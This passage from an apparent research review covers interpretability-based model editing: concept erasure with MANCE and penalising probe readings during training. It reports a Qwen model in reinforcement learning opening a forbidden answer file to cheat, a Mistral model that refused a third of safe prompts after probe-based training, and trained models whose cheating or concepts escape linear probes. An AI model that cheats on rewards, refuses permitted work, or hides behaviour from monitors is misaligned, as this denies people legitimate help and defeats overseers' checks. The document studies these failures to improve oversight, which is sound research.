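The gap probably arises because the two losses train for different things. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to predict every token of the documents, so any damage to its general command of text would have raised the loss. The geometric loss does not directly penalize such damage. It also applied at every token, whereas the month loss applied only at the end of each question. And it set the target spread within each character count to half the original, which could remove other information stored in that spread. Todd and colleagues did not test these possible causes separately. One obvious fix to try is penalizing KL divergence from the original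 model on ordinary text.

Their perplexity test could miss damage because it averages gains and losses. A model that improved on half the text and got worse on the rest could have the same perplexity as before, but its KL divergence from the original model would be above zero. They also tested only their chosen settings, so we can't tell how the damage grows with the strength of the repair.

Among the shapes of other factors, they measured only number planes. After ordinary fine-tuning on months, R² for the fit to an ideal circle at layer 18 rose by 0.23 on average for the sum's planes with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and changed by only about 0.04 for other periods. But at layer 22, the planes with periods 14, 25 and 33 also sharpened, although the original model hardly had them. This change was unintended, and whether it matters is unknown. They did not report whether the repair disturbed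 unrelated shapes, such as the ring of weekdays.

### Why a small edit spreads

Editing one factor can change others because their directions overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so moving an activation 10 units along one changes a probe reading for the other by only about 0.16. Directions for factors that occur together in the data overlap more. With a cosine of 0.2, the same move changes the other reading by 2. The robot policy's gripper edit, which also moved the arm, is an example of this overlap.

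A repair also causes further changes in later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative, where a is the repaired factor and b is an unrelated one. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the neuron outputs zero. If the repair raises a to 0.9, it outputs 0.4, and its output now varies with b as well. The neuron adds this output to the representation along its own direction, as does every other neuron that takes a as input.

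Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that even training on a narrow topic leaves marks that researchers can read by comparing the tuned model's activations with the original's. A small training set therefore does not guarantee a small change.

### Erasing one attribute and keeping the rest

If edits do damage by moving activations to places they never naturally occupy, keeping edits on the natural manifold should reduce the damage. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) tested this idea on concept erasure, which removes information about one attribute, such as a person's gender, from a set of activations.

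MANCE trains a small nonlinear classifier to predict the attribute. For each activation, the classifier's gradient gives the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. A standard method would move the activation along this gradient. MANCE first finds the activation's nearest neighbours among natural, unedited activations and runs PCA on them. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and gives more weight to the directions with more variation. Each step can cover at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. The method repeats this many times and trains a new classifier every eight rounds, because removing the strongest signal can expose a weaker one.

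The full version, MANCE++, starts with two quick corrections. The first, an existing method called LEACE, makes the average activation the same with and without the attribute, so a linear probe can't detect the attribute. The second removes the largest differences in how the two groups of activations vary around their averages.

Avitan and colleagues measured leakage by training a new nonlinear probe on the edited activations and subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. They measured damage as the loss of accuracy on a control attribute. When they erased gender, for example, the control was profession, which is strongly correlated with gender. They did this for three attributes in 13 language models and compared the erasure methods under fixed limits on damage.

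| Method | Leakage, damage up to 1 point | Settings within limit | Leakage, damage up to 5 points | Settings within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 of 39 | 18.6 | 39 of 39 |
| INLP (removes linear directions repeatedly) | 14.1 | 38 of 39 | 13.7 | 39 of 39 |
| IGBP (pushes activations to a probe's boundary) | 9.5 | 37 of 39 | 9.4 | 38 of 39 |
| Obliviator (strongest earlier nonlinear method) | 4.3 | 39 of 39 | 4.0 | 39 of 39 |
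| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 20 of 39 | 10.0 | 32 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 of 39 | 0.0 | 38 of 39 |

MANCE++ had the largest advantage where the attributes were hardest to separate. When profession prediction could worsen by up to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so in none. MANCE++ also did better on 40 attributes of face pictures, such as whether a person is wearing lipstick.

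The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain, because in another table in the paper it is within the 1-point limit in only 13 of the 39 settings. Avitan and colleagues also chose the best step of each iterative method using the same test data on which they reported results, which makes those methods look slightly better than they are.

The row without the manifold constraint is meant to test the hypothesis on its own, but it changes the length of the steps as well as their direction. MANCE moves each activation by λ times its component along the editing direction, and chooses λ separately for each activation to respect the distance limit. The version without the constraint uses the average λ, 29.31, for every activation. Suppose the limit is 1 unit and two activations have components of 0.02 and 1. Their λ values are 50 and 1, which average 25.5. If the unconstrained version uses the same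 formula, it moves the second activation 25.5 units instead of 1. Some of its extra damage may therefore come from steps that are too long. A fair test would move each activation the same distance in both versions.

It is also unclear why staying on the manifold should protect a correlated attribute. If most of the nurses in the data are women, gender and profession vary together, and both kinds of variation lie on the manifold. The results for gender suggest that the method works despite this correlation, but the hypothesis doesn't explain how.

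Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect damage only to the attributes they have labels for. They also measured everything with probes on stored activations, so their results don't show how a model would behave if it ran on the edited activations.

### Using a probe's reading as a training signal

Goodfire has gone further and made probe readings part of training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) keeps the ordinary training objective, which the geometric loss replaced, and adds a penalty for an unwanted concept, such as cheating. The aim is to stop a model from reaching good scores by a shortcut.

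In one experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The task was to combine given numbers into a sum that reaches a target. The model received only a range containing the target. The exact value was in a file that the model was instructed not to open.

With ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15 per cent to 100 per cent within ten updates. Fel and colleagues then fitted a probe at layer 19 to tell forbidden file reads from permitted actions. They took the probe's highest reading in each attempt and subtracted up to 0.4 from the reward for each standard deviation above the average for a group of 32 attempts. The maximum reward was 1, so an attempt two standard deviations above the average could lose most of it.

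Cheating almost disappeared, and the models solved 96 to 98 per cent of the problems without opening the file. A penalty on a random direction had no such effect, and discarding the cheating attempts worked in only one of three training runs. "Honest" has a narrow meaning here, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and a model could get full marks by learning this pattern.

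The better evidence comes from chess puzzles, which the models never trained on. These puzzles also came with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened it in 30 per cent of puzzles, and the model with ordinary training opened it in 99 per cent. The models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4 per cent and solved 48 to 71 per cent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 26 per cent for the original model.

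The penalty can also reduce a model's reliance on a particular feature. Fel and colleagues trained the image model DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which every bird's background matched its type. They found the direction that separates water from land backgrounds and penalised changes in the output along it. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6 per cent to between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

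Side effects appeared when a probe for harmful content supplied the whole reward. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a score for harmful answers fell from 0.70 to 0.01, while general usefulness stayed at 98 per cent of its original level. But the model also refused more harmless requests. The share of safe prompts it answered fell from 98 to 80 per cent in one test set, and from 91 to 67 per cent on prompts that were not used to choose the model. The paper describes this as "a few more refusals", which understates the change, since the model refused a third of the safe prompts in the second group. With longer training, the answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well on harmfulness but were useless.

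### When the probe stops working

A probe works because its reading correlates with the behaviour in the activations it was fitted on. Training the model to lower that reading can break the correlation. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating with activations that the probe no longer detects. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

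The penalty's effect depends heavily on how it enters training. If the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the probe's reading, it can lower the reading directly by changing the activations. If the reading only adjusts the reward, training changes which attempts are likely and puts less pressure on the model to change how it represents a given text. Fel and colleagues compared the two methods by running the original probe, and then a newly fitted one, on the same set of old texts.

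| Experiment | Original probe before training | After, weights adjusted through the probe | After, reading used only as a reward | New linear probe after adjustment through the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file (balanced accuracy) | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers (AUC, 50 updates) | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |

Longer training made this worse. After 400 updates through the probe, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Probes from layer 6 onwards also lost accuracy, so moving the old probes to another layer would not have solved the problem. The activations had also grown, and the loss skipped any above a set size, which accounted for part of the apparent success.

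Even when the file probe was used only as a reward, its error rate rose from 2 per cent to between 10 and 13 per cent. That rate is good enough for some purposes, but not for detecting a rare behaviour, where false alarms would outnumber the real cases. The new probes did well, but fitting them requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour. Fel and colleagues also tested on old texts rather than on what the trained models wrote, so a new form of cheating could have escaped both probes.

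Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes an earlier project that used probes as rewards to reduce false statements. It reports no unintended effects and a probe that still worked as a monitor. The newer results suggest that these outcomes depend on the method and the length of training.

### Where the concept goes

Fel and colleagues describe three ways in which a probe can stop detecting a concept. One is that the concept moves to a new direction, where a newly fitted linear probe finds it. This happened with the bird backgrounds when the researchers kept penalising the original direction. Another is that the concept disappears from the layer altogether, which happened with some forms of the penalty.

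A layer can also store the background in a nonlinear form. Suppose x is 1 for a water background and −1 for land, and c is an unrelated feature of the bird that is 1 or −1 equally often. A layer that stores c and the product xc represents water as (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and land as (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both backgrounds have the same average, and no straight line separates them, so no linear probe can classify all four points correctly. But a later layer can recover the background by multiplying the two numbers, because c × xc = c²x = x.

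When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at layer 9 of the bird classifier, the original probe's AUC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later the linear probes worked again. This agrees with the leakage Avitan and colleagues found after LEACE, and helps explain why their method also corrects for how the groups spread.

Updating the probe often does not fully solve the problem. In a small artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the direction of an unwanted feature and removed it during training. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the feature came back in a linear form, along directions that the network also used for wanted features. Erasing it again cut accuracy to about 50 per cent, although a network without the feature could have reached 65 per cent. When they removed it every 10 steps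 or more often, the feature moved into a nonlinear form. A linear probe then found almost nothing (R² of at most 0.014), but a nonlinear probe recovered the feature almost perfectly (0.99), and the network still used it. These results come from one training run per setting, in a network far simpler than a language model. Booth reports that even the largest models in the paper are about 300 times smaller than the leading ones, and Fel and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the paper's mostly favourable results will hold at that scale.

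### Measurements kept out of training

The practical safeguard is to keep some measurements out of both training and the choice between trained models. The safe prompts in the Mistral experiment show why the choice between models matters. The researchers accepted only models that answered at least 80 per cent of one set, and the model they chose scored exactly 80 on it. Its score of 67 per cent on unseen prompts was a better guide to how often it would refuse harmless requests.

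The same applies to geometry. Todd and colleagues measured the fit to the helix in the three coordinates that their loss trained, so the better fit mainly confirms that training worked as intended. A better geometric check would rely on something the loss did not use, such as a newly fitted probe, the planes of another factor, or a steering test on new prompts.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) applies this separation to a model that learns to cheat on coding problems. The researchers set aside problems for fitting the probe, fitted it on 80 per cent of the resulting examples and tested it on the rest. They built similar probes for medical chat and biography writing, but used only the coding probe in training. A separate program decided whether each answer was a cheat, so a model could not pass the final evaluation just by lowering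 the probe's reading. But the same program had labelled the examples used to fit the probe. If it misses a kind of cheating, the probe will probably miss it too, and the final evaluation won't reveal the mistake.
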